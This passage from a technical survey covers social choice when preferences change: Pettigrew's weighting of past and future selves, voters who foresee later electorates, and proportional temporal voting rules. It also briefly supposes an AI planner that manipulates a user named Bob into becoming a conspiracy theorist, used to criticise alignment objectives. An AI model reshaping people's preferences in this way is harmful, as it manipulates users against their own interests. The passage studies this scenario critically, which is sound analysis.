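In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will value that job at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values won't change. Suppose her past selves get no weight, her present self gets weight α, and her future self gets 1 − α. The police job is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than the conservation job's 5 if α is below 5/7.

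Unlike real-time reward, this rule has every self judge the whole course of events. Aneri's present score of 3 counts even for years when she will be happy in the police. In Bob's case, natural Bob gives the content −100 in every round, not just the first. Always showing the content beats doing nothing only if natural Bob's weight is below 0.45, but the rule doesn't guarantee him a weight that high. With ten rounds and equal weights for each round's self, his weight is 0.1, so the planner turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

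The weights therefore matter a lot, and Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on them. The main suggestion, drawn from Parfit's work on personal identity, is that selves should count for more if they are more closely connected to the present self, such as through shared memories or values. In one example, Fernando can make a binding pledge to give 10% of his pension to charity, knowing that he will later want the money for his children. The more extreme his later preference, the less his later self has in common with his present self, so the less weight it gets. This weighting also limits the bidding war between Bob's selves.

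But the similarity between a person's old and new values is a poor guide to whether the change is an improvement. If influenced Bob's preferences get less weight because his values have changed, so do the preferences of someone who has given up a prejudice.

A separate problem is whether the preferences of past selves should count. When Parfit was young, he wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on its lasting. He asked whether it gave him a reason to write poems after he had lost it. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that past desires should count for nothing. Pettigrew disagrees, using the example of Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and then came to care only about physics. Her earlier selves made sacrifices that helped her win a university place, so she may reasonably give their wishes some weight, as a granddaughter might give weight to the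 wishes of a grandmother who sacrificed for her.

Brandt also discusses a case, which he attributes to Parfit and James Griffin, of a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed. Many people think he should not call one, which seems to show that past values count. Pettigrew replies that the atheist's values may not have changed, and that he may just be tempted to act against them. A planner who sees only people's choices would find it hard to distinguish such temptation from a change in values.

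Another objection is that different selves' utilities may not be comparable, the same problem Kulkarni and Neth's planner faces when comparing profiles. If the 10 that Aneri's later self gives the police job equals a 6 on her present scale, the threshold for α falls from 5/7 to 1/3. Paul also questions whether people can know the utilities of a self they have not yet become.

Pettigrew's rule also explains why later approval is a bad test. In one of his cases, a diner must choose between two menus, each with a pill that changes their tastes. The scores below use made-up numbers.

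| Menu | Later score for lemon sorbet | Later score for chocolate ice cream | Dessert served |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pill A | 8 | 10 | Lemon sorbet |
| Pill B | −10 | −8 | Chocolate ice cream |

After pill A, the diner loves the lemon dessert they are given but would have preferred chocolate. After pill B, they hate the chocolate dessert they are given but would have hated lemon more. Menu A is clearly better, even though only menu B gives the diner the dessert they prefer. We should therefore compare the menus by how much the diner likes the dessert they get, not by whether they prefer it to the other one.

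This is a problem for *Constructive Alignment*, which proposes a "reflective endorsement" constraint. The constraint rules out a policy if the person, judging by their final preferences, would be too dissatisfied with what happened compared with a readily available alternative. If the other dessert counts as such an alternative, the constraint favours menu B. It also allows the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since Bob fully approves once influenced. Protection for Bob would have to come from the proposal's other constraints, including one on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and from the limits on manipulation it calls for.

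### From one person to a club

Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to groups by letting θ represent a group's combined preferences, and they cite Parkes and Procaccia as a starting point. In the two-state club, starting from a split and again with γ = 0.9, much then depends on the choice of evaluator.

| Whose preferences count | Always a | Always b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members as they are each month (real-time) | 30 | 44.5 |
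| Members as they were at the start (initial) | 30 | 20 |
| Members as they end up (final) | 30 | 50 |
| Members as they would be if the club always chose a | 30 | 20 |
| Members as they would be if the club always chose b | 5.5 | 44.5 |

The last two rows apply natural shifts reward with different baselines. The club always goes on some outing, so there is no obvious "do nothing" baseline, and the rule favours whichever baseline is used. ParetoUD has the same problem more strongly, because it gives a veto to every evaluation that any member could come to have. If the baseline is always a, the evaluation of a's supporters rules out every month of b, and the reverse holds if the baseline is always b.

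Pettigrew's rule gives answers between those in the initial and final rows. If a convert's later self has weight w and their original self has weight 1 − w, always choosing b is worth 20 + 30w, which is more than always choosing a is worth if w is above 1/3.

A planner for a group has to combine evaluations across people and across each person's selves. The order in which the planner does this makes no difference if the planner adds everything up with fixed weights, but it can matter if the planner gives priority to whoever is worst off. Suppose Ann and Ben will spend two years with either a or b. Each gets 4 a year from a. Ann loves b at first and then tires of it, while Ben is indifferent to b at first and then comes to love it.

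| Option b | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 |

If the planner first adds up each person's scores over the two years, both people get 10 from b and 8 from a, so b is better for the worst-off person. If the planner instead takes the worst-off person's score in each year and adds those up, b gets 0 + 0 and a gets 4 + 4, so a is better.

The order can also matter for a planner who only takes averages, if people disagree about what will happen. In an example of Pettigrew's, Maura and Noni can stay home, which both value at 0, or see a film that is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura values the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni's values are the reverse. Each is 75% sure that the film is the one they would like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. Their expectations therefore average 1, which favours going. But whichever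 film is showing, their actual utilities average −1, which favours staying home.

The same numbers apply if the uncertainty is about their later selves. Suppose Maura and Noni could take up a new hobby that one of them would come to love and the other to hate, and each is 75% sure of being the one who loves it. Both want to try it, although the planner knows that their average utility will be −1 whichever of them loves it. Pettigrew would combine utilities only after describing the possibilities in enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about, so the planner would reject the hobby. If Maura and Noni agreed on the probabilities, the result would be −1 whether the planner first averaged their utilities or first calculated each person's expected utility.

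Recent work on AI doesn't settle whether to combine preferences across people first or across time first. Carroll and colleagues suggest using a collective's combined preferences, which means combining people's preferences at each moment first. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that is instead based on how satisfied each party is over a whole course of events. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Pettigrew's proposal and study lock-in across a population.

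The case for adding up each person's years first is that a good year can compensate someone for a bad one only if both years are theirs. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* notes that nearly everyone accepts such trade-offs within a life, such as going to the dentist, and that utilitarianism also makes them between lives. Steuwer argues in *One by One* that respecting the separateness of persons requires considering each person's point of view separately.

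But this argument is weaker if people's values change. If Ann has little in common with her later self, her enjoyment in the first year does little to compensate that self for the second. A planner who counts Ann and Ben as two people chooses b, but one who counts them as four selves chooses a, because the worst-off self gets 4 from a and 0 from b.

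## Voters who foresee the effect of today's vote on later votes

The planner in a social choice MDP controls both current and later decisions, while voters usually control only the current one. If the result changes who votes next time, or what those people want, voters may reject an option they like because of what later voters would then do.

Economists describe such votes with a Markov voting equilibrium, a rule that gives the decision voters will make in each situation. Each voter expects later voters to follow the rule and values every situation with the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, using their own utilities in place of a planner's reward. The rule is an equilibrium if, in every situation, its choice beats or ties every other option in a majority vote of the people entitled to vote at that point.

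The definition also assumes that people vote as if their own vote decides the result. Otherwise a unanimous vote for an option that everyone dislikes could be an equilibrium, because no single voter could change the result.

### A reform that every voter likes and most reject

Suppose three voters choose among policies 0, 1 and 2 in each round, starting from policy 0. Adopting policy 1 gives the vote to two newcomers with the same preferences as voter 3.

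| | Policy 0 | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Voter 2 (today's median) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Voter 3 and the newcomers | 0 | 2 | 3 |

All three current voters prefer policy 1 to policy 0. But once the newcomers can vote, voter 3 becomes the median, and the group moves to policy 2 by three votes to two and stays there. For voter 2, adopting policy 1 is therefore worth

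1 − (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 1 − γ/(1 − γ) = (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)

This is negative whenever γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.9 it is −8, and voter 1 expects −17.5, so the reform loses by two votes to one. The legislature that Roessler and colleagues describe rejected its moderate reform for the same reason.

A planner who controlled the later rounds would adopt policy 1 and keep it. The three current voters would then gain 5, 10 and 20, and this choice would also give the highest total if the planner counted the newcomers. With foresight, voter 2 misses that gain of 10 but also avoids a loss of 8, because short-sighted voters would adopt policy 1 and end up with policy 2.

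A patient voter here gives up an immediate gain to avoid later losses, unlike the patient planner of the two-state club, who accepted an early loss.

The group could avoid the problem by requiring four votes out of five for any later change. Voters 1 and 2 could then block policy 2, and everyone would support policy 1. This fails if a simple majority can repeal the requirement, because the newcomers and voter 3 would do so. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* extends its analysis to voters who look ahead when deciding whether to replace their voting rule. Such voters may keep a rule they would otherwise replace, because the replacement would not last.

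In the example, the electorate changes but everyone's tastes stay the same. Suppose instead that nobody joins, but living under policy 1 would make voter 2 value policy 2 at 3 instead of −1. Voter 2 would then vote for policy 2 in the next round. Adopting policy 1 is still worth −8 by voter 2's present tastes, but it is worth 1 + 27 = 28 by the tastes voter 2 will have in each round. The threshold of one half therefore holds for a change of taste only if voters judge the future by their present preferences.

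### Clubs that choose their own members

The general theory of votes that change the electorate begins with *Dynamic voting in clubs*, a 1999 discussion paper by the economist Kevin Roberts, later published as Roberts (2015). In its model, members vote each round on the size of their club, people join and leave in a fixed order of seniority, and tastes never change. The main assumption is that less senior people always gain more, or lose less, from a larger club than more senior people do.

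Under this assumption, an equilibrium always exists, although it may involve some randomness. Each vote produces the result that the member of median seniority wants, given what later median members will do. The club either only grows or only shrinks until it reaches a size at which it stays.

The median member may dislike that size. Roberts calls this an intrinsic steady state, because the members' expectation of what would follow a change keeps the club there. Such states disappear if members are impatient enough.

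In a trade union, for example, members may gain from sharing with fewer people, as long as they keep their own places. Suppose seven workers share an income of 84 a month equally, so each gets 12. If the union shrinks, the least senior leave first and get nothing, and tied votes go to the smaller size. Worker 4, the median in seniority, would get 21 if the union cut itself to four. But the three more senior workers would then outvote worker 4, cut the union to three and get 28 each.

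Worker 4 therefore compares 21 for one month with 12 every month, and votes against the cut whenever γ is above 3/7. A union of three is also stable at that level of patience, because worker 2 fears being expelled next. Foresight thus protects workers 5, 6 and 7, whom a short-sighted majority would have expelled, although worker 4 votes only out of self-interest. A planner who added up the money would be indifferent to the union's size, since the total is always 84, and a planner who gave priority to the worst off would keep all seven.

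Roberts also shows that if the median member's gain from each change always equals the average gain, voting leads to the same choices as a planner who maximizes the total welfare of current members. This planner's objective changes whenever the membership does. For voting to match a planner who counts future members too, the club must also be able to charge newcomers the full value of joining and share the proceeds. It then moves to the best size in one step.

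Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended this reasoning from clubs to constitutions in a 2012 article. A constitution can be stable even when a group powerful enough to change it prefers an alternative, because that alternative would then be replaced by something the group likes less. Their 2015 paper, *Political Economy in a Changing World*, also lets payoffs and political power change by chance. It assumes that institutions and types of people can each be put in order, with preferences and power following that order. Under these conditions, an equilibrium without randomized choices exists.

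Acemoglu and colleagues apply the model to societies in which a radical group might seize power. They find conditions under which this threat leads to repression of less radical groups, and show that a period of radical rule can have lasting effects on politics. In this application, power changes hands partly through decisions and partly through luck, so voters have to weigh both how likely a bad successor is and how much they would lose under one.

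### Policies that move power to somebody else

A policy can shift power even when nobody joins or leaves the group. Bai and Lagunoff (2011), in *On the Faustian Dynamics of Policy and Political Power*, study leaders who care only about policy but know that today's policy affects who will lead next. A leader can choose the policy they prefer and lose power, or compromise to keep it. The leader can also be the pivotal voter. In the model, tastes are fixed and everyone knows how policy affects power.

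In the main example, the state is a stock of public capital, such as roads. Investing an amount *a* costs the leader *a*²/2, and each unit of capital is worth *f* to the leader in every round it exists. Votes are weighted by income, so more public capital can shift power towards people who want even more of it.

Suppose capital lasts one round, γ = 0.9, and there is none at the start. The first leader has f = 10, and each unit of capital raises the next leader's f by 0.394. If the first leader's power were permanent, they would invest 0.9 × 10 = 9 in every round. Solving for the equilibrium, in which each leader anticipates the next, gives

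investment = 6.975 + 0.5 × current capital

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent leader | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Leaders who can lose power | 7.0 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 13.95 |

The first leader invests about 2 less than they would like, to slow the shift of power to successors who would spend too much by that leader's standards. Power still shifts, and investment soon exceeds the permanent leader's level. Bai and Lagunoff prove that policy follows this pattern, cautious at first and changing more later, whenever capital starts below its long-run level and the link between capital and power is positive but not too strong. If more capital instead moves power towards people who want less of it, policy can swing back and forth.

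The permanent leader can also represent a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utility. A planner with an average f of 10 would invest 9 each round, so the voters' path starts too low and ends too high. With an average of 15.5, the planner would invest 13.95 from the start, and the voters' path would be wrong only in taking too long to reach that level.

Leaders sometimes adopt a policy even when they foresee that they will lose power as a result. Bai and Lagunoff give the example of the May 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which protected British agriculture. The supporters of the Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, voted for repeal even though they knew it would be politically damaging. The government fell within a month, and the divided party spent most of the following decades out of office.

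### Learning who gains from a reform

Voters may also change their minds about a reform because they learn how it affects them. Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, asks how long a group will keep trying a reform while its members gradually find this out. In this model, the electorate and the voters' underlying tastes stay the same, but new information can change whether voters prefer the reform to the status quo.

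In a simplified version of the problem, three voters each get 4 per round from the status quo. A reform would give each voter either 5 or 0, with equal probability and independently of the others. A brief, free trial would reveal who gains and who loses, and the majority would then choose permanently between the reform and the status quo. The possible results for one voter are as follows.

| Result of the trial | Probability | Payoff per round |
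| --- | --- | --- |
| This voter and at least one other win, and the reform passes | 3/8 | 5 |
| This voter loses and the other two win, and the reform passes | 1/8 | 0 |
| At most one voter wins, and the reform fails | 4/8 | 4 |

The average is 31/8, or 3.875, which is less than 4, so all three vote against free information. A voter who could decide alone after the trial would expect 4.5. The difference of 0.625 comes from two risks. In the first, which Strulovici calls the loser trap, winners impose the reform on a loser. This lowers the average by 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. In the second, winner frustration, a winner can't get enough support to keep the reform. This lowers the average by 1 × 1/8 = 0.125.

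A planner would hold the trial and adopt the reform only if all three voters won, since with two winners the three would get 10 in total, compared with 12 under the status quo. This policy is worth 4.125 per voter. Requiring unanimity to adopt the reform gives the same result, so under that rule the voters would agree to the trial. But if winners got 10 instead of 5, two winners would be enough to justify the reform. Majority rule would then be worth 5.75 per voter and unanimity only 4.75. Strulovici proves more generally that no fixed threshold is always better than another.

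In the full model, an odd number of voters decide at every moment whether to continue the reform. Each winner learns at a random time that they are a winner, and everyone can see this. Voters who have had no good news grow steadily more pessimistic. If they still hold the majority when their chance of winning falls to a certain level, they stop the reform.

That level is always higher than for someone deciding alone. In one of Strulovici's numerical cases, the status quo yields 1, and the reform yields 10 on average for winners and nothing for losers. A single decision-maker gives up on the reform when the chance of winning falls to 1%. When the known winners are one short of a majority, his equations imply that the others give up at 2.5% in a group of 17 and at about 8.2% in a group of 101. As the group grows, the level approaches 10%, where the reform's expected immediate payoff equals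 the status quo's, and voters come to behave as if learning had no value.

Majorities also stop trying a reform sooner than a planner who maximizes total welfare would. The planner keeps control of later decisions and counts the gains of known winners, while the majority, who are still unsure whether they will gain, ignore them. When one person learns that they gain from the reform, the others become more willing to continue it, as long as known winners remain a minority, because they are then more likely to keep the reform if they win too.

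The result depends on the kind of news people receive. If only losers learn how the reform affects them, through sudden losses, the remaining voters may ignore those losses and continue the reform for too long. If both winners and losers learn how it affects them, voters may reject a reform whose expected payoff is higher than the status quo's. When someone turns out to be a loser, the others can become more willing to continue, because they are less likely to be outvoted by winners, but they can become less willing when someone turns out to be a winner. A voter then has reason to fear that the reform will continue mainly when it is bad for them.

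When only winners learn whether they benefit from a reform, a schedule of voting thresholds fixed at the outset can produce the planner's result. The number of votes needed to continue the reform rises over time, since a worthwhile reform should produce more and more winners. Voters who start out identical would all agree to the planner's policy. But if they can only choose the next threshold at each vote, the result can again differ from the planner's, because the voters who are still uncertain will set the threshold in their own interest.

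Laboratory evidence is less favourable to such commitments. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested a simplified version of the theory with groups of people. Simple majority rule performed better than the theoretically optimal rule, which allowed no votes during the intermediate stages of the experiment.

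## Fairness across many votes when preferences change for outside reasons

In Strulovici's model, voters decide repeatedly on the same reform. Many groups instead face a new question at each vote, and their members' preferences change for reasons unrelated to earlier results. These groups don't have to consider how the outcome of one vote will affect later preferences, but the same people may still lose every time.

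Temporal voting, also called perpetual voting, deals with this problem. A fixed set of n voters picks one option in each of T rounds. Voters mark the options they approve, and both the options and the approvals may change between rounds. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which they approve the winner. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) credits Martin Lackner with introducing the framework in 2020 and gives the example of friends who go out together every week without knowing what any of them will want in later weeks.

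Suppose ten members vote in ten rounds. Six always approve only *a*, and the other four always approve only *b*. These labels can stand for different outings each week, as long as the same six members favor one outing and the same four favor the other. If the most approved option wins every round, *a* wins all ten and the minority gets nothing. In a proportional sequence, *a* wins six rounds and *b* wins four, which lowers the total number of approvals for winning options from 10 × 6 = 60 to 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52.

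### What a group can claim

A group S agrees in a round if all its members approve some common option, and it wins a round if at least one member approves the winner. If S agrees in t rounds, its claim is

claim(S) = ⌊t × |S| / n⌋

where |S| is the number of members and the brackets mean rounding down. The four supporters of b agree in all ten rounds and can claim four. If they agreed in only five rounds, they could claim two. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study three axioms based on such claims.

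| Axiom | What every group S must get |
| --- | --- |
| Justified representation (JR) | rounds won by S ≥ min(1, claim(S)) |
| Proportional justified representation (PJR) | rounds won by S ≥ claim(S) |
| Extended justified representation (EJR) | satisfaction of some member of S ≥ claim(S) |

Each axiom also has a weak version that protects only groups that agree in every round.

PJR allows a group's wins to be split among its members. One example from Chandak and colleagues has four voters and eight rounds. Voter 1 always approves a and b, and voter 2 always approves a and c, so together they can claim four rounds. Choosing b twice and c twice is enough for PJR, although each then approves only two winners. EJR requires one of them to approve four winners, which choosing a four times would achieve. EJR guarantees the other only two, the number each can claim alone.

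A more generous rule would base a group's claim on all the rounds, even if its members agree in only one. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule cannot always be satisfied. Suppose twelve voters have six rounds. In the first, they split into three camps of four, and in the other five each voter wants something different. Any two voters from the same camp could claim 6 × 2/12 = 1 round, so at most one member of each camp could go without a win. The first round satisfies one camp. The other two camps each need at least three satisfied members, and each remaining round can satisfy only one voter. That takes six more rounds, but only five are left.

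### Keeping a record of who has lost

A simple rule compensates losers by giving each voter a weight that grows with their losses and picking the option with the largest total weight. With a weight of one plus the number of losses, the club's minority gets its four rounds. But if the blocs have six, three and one members, then over many rounds the two larger blocs win about two thirds and one third of the time, and the single voter never wins because the other blocs' total weights grow faster. This violates lower quota, which requires each bloc to win at least its proportional share rounded down. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, use this axiom and a matching upper quota to compare rules.

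Sequential Phragmén, based on a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for Swedish parliamentary elections, keeps a better record. Every decision creates a load of 1, which the rule distributes among people who approve the winner. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible. If a set of voters S takes on the new load, each member ends up with

(1 + the sum of the loads in S) / |S|

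For each option, the rule uses the set of approving voters that makes this number smallest. Voters who keep losing keep a low load, so the options they approve gain priority. In the club, with ties going to a, the rule works as follows.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load if a wins | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
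| Load if b wins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Winner | a | b | a | a | b | a | b | a | a | b |

The rule tracks each member's load separately, so it still works when alliances change. After round 3, supporters of a have a load of 0.33 and supporters of b have 0.25. If a new issue now splits the club evenly, five former supporters of a might be on one side and everyone else on the other. Winning would bring the first side's load to 0.53 or the second side's to 0.47, so the second side wins.

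Chandak and colleagues proved that this rule always satisfies PJR. The club illustrates the argument. If the minority had won only three of the ten rounds, another win for b would raise its members' loads to (3 + 1)/4 = 1. The majority would have won seven rounds, for a load of 7/6, but the rule would have chosen b instead of giving the majority a seventh win. The general proof applies the same comparison to every group, over the rounds in which its members agree.

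*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) shows that voters can distort the record by misreporting their preferences. Under this rule, nobody can gain in the current round by misreporting, but a voter can gain later. Suppose three voters all like a in round 1 and want different things in round 2. If they vote honestly, each has a load of 1/3 after round 1, and a tie-break decides round 2. If voter 3 pretends to want b in round 1, a still wins, but the other two voters carry loads of 1/2 each and voter 3 carries none, so voter 3 wins round 2 as well. Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that fully prevents such free-riding and also satisfies a proportionality axiom exactly. Serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns choosing the winner, prevents free-riding but can fall short of PJR, though the shortfall doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

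### What a rule has to know in advance

Sequential Phragmén is an online rule, meaning that each round's decision depends only on the ballots so far. Its guarantee therefore holds after every round. A semi-online rule can also use the total number of rounds, and an offline rule can use the ballots from all rounds for each decision.

| Known in advance | Rule | Axioms satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
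| Nothing | Sequential Phragmén | PJR, but not even weak EJR |
| Number of rounds | Method of Equal Shares | Weak EJR, but not PJR |
| All ballots | Proportional Approval Voting | EJR, and therefore PJR and JR |

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 1, and the winner's supporters in each round pay a total of n/T. Proportional Approval Voting gives a sequence 1 point for each voter's first win, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. It picks the sequence with the most points. In the club, a seventh win for a would add 6/7 of a point but take away b's fourth win, which is worth 1 point, so a wins only six rounds.

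Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025) proved in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* that no semi-online rule can always satisfy EJR. Guaranteeing EJR therefore requires knowing future ballots.

Freeman, Zahedi and Conitzer, in *Fair Social Choice in Dynamic Settings*, build fairness into the objective instead. They maximize Nash welfare, the product of everyone's total utility over all rounds, which is zero if anyone gets nothing. Suppose the options in each of two rounds give two people utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1). Maximizing the product within each round gives (1, 1) twice, so the product of the totals is 2 × 2 = 4. Choosing (3, 0) once and (0, 3) once gives 3 × 3 = 9. In the club, if a wins k times, the product is k⁶ × (10 − k)⁴, which is largest at k = 6, the proportional split.

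Freeman and colleagues compared four online rules with the offline optimum in simulations. All four reached at least 80% of the optimum when everyone's utilities came from the same distribution, or when two halves of the group took turns having the larger potential gains. When one half of the group had its larger gains in the early rounds and the other half in the later rounds, the best online rule reached more than 60% of the optimum and the other three less than 30%. A planner who can see the future can let the first group keep winning early on because the other group's turn will come, but a planner without that knowledge would risk leaving the other group worse off if its turn never came.

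### Checking the axioms and using rankings

Elkind and colleagues showed that checking whether a finished sequence of winners satisfies JR, PJR or EJR is coNP-complete, even with two options. No fast method can therefore work in every case unless P = NP. The difficulty is the number of possible groups of voters, since thirty voters can form more than a billion groups. Checking is fast if voters never withdraw an approval.

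Some stronger axioms are easier to check. Phillips and colleagues introduced EJR+, which implies EJR and also protects groups whose members agree only in part. For each option, round and number of wins, checking EJR+ requires examining only one group: everyone who approves the option in that round and has fewer than that many wins. An offline rule can always satisfy EJR+, and a computer can quickly find a sequence of decisions that satisfies it. A sequence that fails EJR+ may still satisfy EJR.

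*Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) goes further with FJR+, another offline axiom that is fast to satisfy and to check. It starts from the largest number of group members who can agree on one option in each round. Suppose a group contains six of ten voters, and these numbers are 4, 3, 3 and 2 over four rounds. Their sum is 12, which exceeds ten, so FJR+ requires that at least one of the six win a round, while EJR+ guarantees the group nothing.

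Rankings are harder, because they don't show which options a voter finds acceptable. Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, treat each voter's top few options as approved and require the axioms to hold wherever the cutoff lies. They prove that no rule can guarantee any version of EJR under this requirement. For example, suppose ten voters choose among a, b and c in each of ten rounds, and five always rank them acb while the other five always rank them bca. If only first choices count as approved, each half is entitled to five rounds, so a and b must win five times each. If the top two count, everyone approves c, so at least one voter must approve the winner in all ten rounds, but when a and b win five times each, every voter approves only five of the winners.

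PJR still holds in this example because the group's ten wins can come from different members. With one cutoff for all voters and rounds, an offline rule can always satisfy PJR, but no semi-online rule can guarantee even JR. If each voter can have a different cutoff in each round, no rule can guarantee JR or PJR. Serial dictatorship then comes as close to PJR in the worst case as any rule can, even one that sees all the ballots.

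### The cost in total approvals

Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, measured how far each axiom can lower the total number of approvals. The results assume offline planning, at least as many rounds as voters, and at least one approval per voter in each round. For JR, the best possible total is at most

T / (T − n + 2√n − 1)

times the best total under the axiom. With 100 voters this is about 5.3 for 100 rounds, but only 1.09 for 1,000. PJR, EJR and EJR+ don't become cheap in the same way. Their worst-case ratio can still grow in proportion to √n when the number of rounds is a fixed multiple of n.

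Suppose ten of the 100 voters share a favourite, and each of the other 90 wants something that nobody else does. Over 1,000 rounds, always choosing the shared favourite produces 10,000 approvals. JR requires one win for each of the other 90, which lowers the total to 9,190. PJR requires ten wins for each of them, which lowers it to 1,900. That is a large drop, but the 10,000 approvals all came from a tenth of the voters.

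Such cases may also be rare in practice. Chandak and colleagues applied the rules to ballots from elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most approved option each time, and average satisfaction was almost as high.

### When the winner changes the next ballots

All these results assume that ballots don't depend on the winners. An offline axiom is defined for a single list of present and future ballots. If today's winner changes tomorrow's approvals, each sequence of winners produces its own list, so a sequence can be proportional only with respect to the ballots it produces.

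Sequential Phragmén still satisfies PJR in this sense, because its guarantee covers any ballots that arrive, including ones that respond to earlier winners. EJR, however, may become impossible. Suppose one player sets each round's ballots after seeing the earlier winners, and a second player then picks the winner, trying to satisfy EJR. In a finite game like this, one of the players can always force a win, and by Elkind and colleagues' result, it isn't always the second. So ballots can respond to winners in ways that leave no sequence satisfying EJR, even though every fixed list of ballots has a sequence that does.

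A rule can also look fair because it changed what the minority wants. Suppose the club's four supporters of b switch permanently to a once a has won three rounds in a row. They switch after round 3 under majority rule, but never under Sequential Phragmén, because a never wins three rounds in a row there.

| | Majority rule | Sequential Phragmén |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minority's wins, by the ballots cast | 7 | 4 |
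| Minority's wins, by its original preferences | 0 | 4 |
| Total approvals, by the ballots cast | 88 | 52 |

Majority rule satisfies EJR and has the higher total and Nash welfare when measured by the ballots cast, but it fails even JR when measured by the original ballots.

Tracking past losses doesn't always prevent this. If two wins in a row for option a are enough to change the minority's minds, they switch to a after round 4 under Sequential Phragmén too. Their loads are then 0.25, against 0.5 for the majority. Option a wins round 5 with everyone's approval, which brings all ten loads to 0.5. The minority therefore loses the advantage it had built up from past losses through a win for the option that had been beating it.

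If the minority had instead come to like a after round 3 for outside reasons, the ballots under majority rule would be the same, but the seven wins would be much better evidence of fair treatment. An axiom that refers only to ballots and winners must treat the two cases alike. Using the original ballots throughout would catch the problem in the first case, but in the second it would mean choosing b for people who no longer want it.

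## How social influence before a vote changes its result

One outside reason the club's minority might come to prefer *a* is conversation with the other members. Their new ballots would then depend on who talks to whom as well as on what each member first wanted. Models of opinion dynamics describe the opinions that result from such conversations, and adding a vote at the end shows when the conversations change the winner. In the models below, people influence one another before the vote, and the result does not affect their opinions.

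### Averaging other people's opinions

In DeGroot averaging, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, an opinion is a number. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and pᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j. Each person's shares add up to 1.

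Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay will vote on a proposal. Each has an opinion between 0 (complete opposition) and 1 (complete support), and votes yes if it is above 0.5. The attention shares come from an example in Vojnović's *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026).

| | Attention to Dana | Attention to Eli | Attention to Fay | Starting opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
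| Dana | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Eli | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Fay | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

If they voted now, the proposal would fail by two votes to one. After one round of averaging, Dana is at 0.61 and the others are each at 0.48, so it would still fail. After two rounds, Dana is at 0.53 and the others are each at 0.51, so it would pass unanimously. With more rounds, all three opinions approach 0.5125.

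This limit is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and the weights depend only on the attention shares. A person's weight is the total attention they receive, including from themselves, with each person's attention multiplied by that person's own weight. Dana's weight w satisfies w = 0.4w + 0.2(1 − w), so w = 1/4, and Eli and Fay have 3/8 each. Dana has the least influence because Dana gives the others 0.6 in total and receives 0.4 from them. Everyone has the same weight only if each person receives as much attention as they give.

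If Eli and Fay listened to Dana half as much and trusted themselves more, Dana's weight would fall to 1/7. The group would settle at 0.44, and everyone would vote against the proposal. If Dana instead stopped listening to the others, Dana would have all the weight, and everyone would end up at 1.

With enough discussion, averaging also makes the result of a majority vote depend on the weighted mean of the initial opinions instead of their median, which is 0.35. Even if all three members had equal weight, they would settle at 0.57 and pass a proposal that two of them had opposed. If the group instead decided by averaging its members' opinions, it would get 0.57 with or without this equal-weight discussion. Lorenz and Neumann report a similar contrast in a different model, where social influence made group decisions more accurate under voting but not under averaging.

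Vojnović applies the weights to AI models that each train on their own preference data while observing one another. The first model has 1/4 of the attention and prefers response y₀ to y₁ by 6 units. The other two have 3/4 between them, and each prefers y₁ by 1 unit. If the models judge responses against a fixed standard, the strength of their preferences counts, so y₀ gets 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, y₁ gets 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, and all three models settle on y₀. If they instead judge a response by how often it beats the group's current responses, a preference counts only by how far it raises the chance of winning above even odds. That is at most 0.5 for the first model and 0.23 for the others. With the same attention shares, y₀ then gets at most 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125, y₁ gets 3/4 × 0.23 = 0.17, and y₁ wins.

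### Stubbornness

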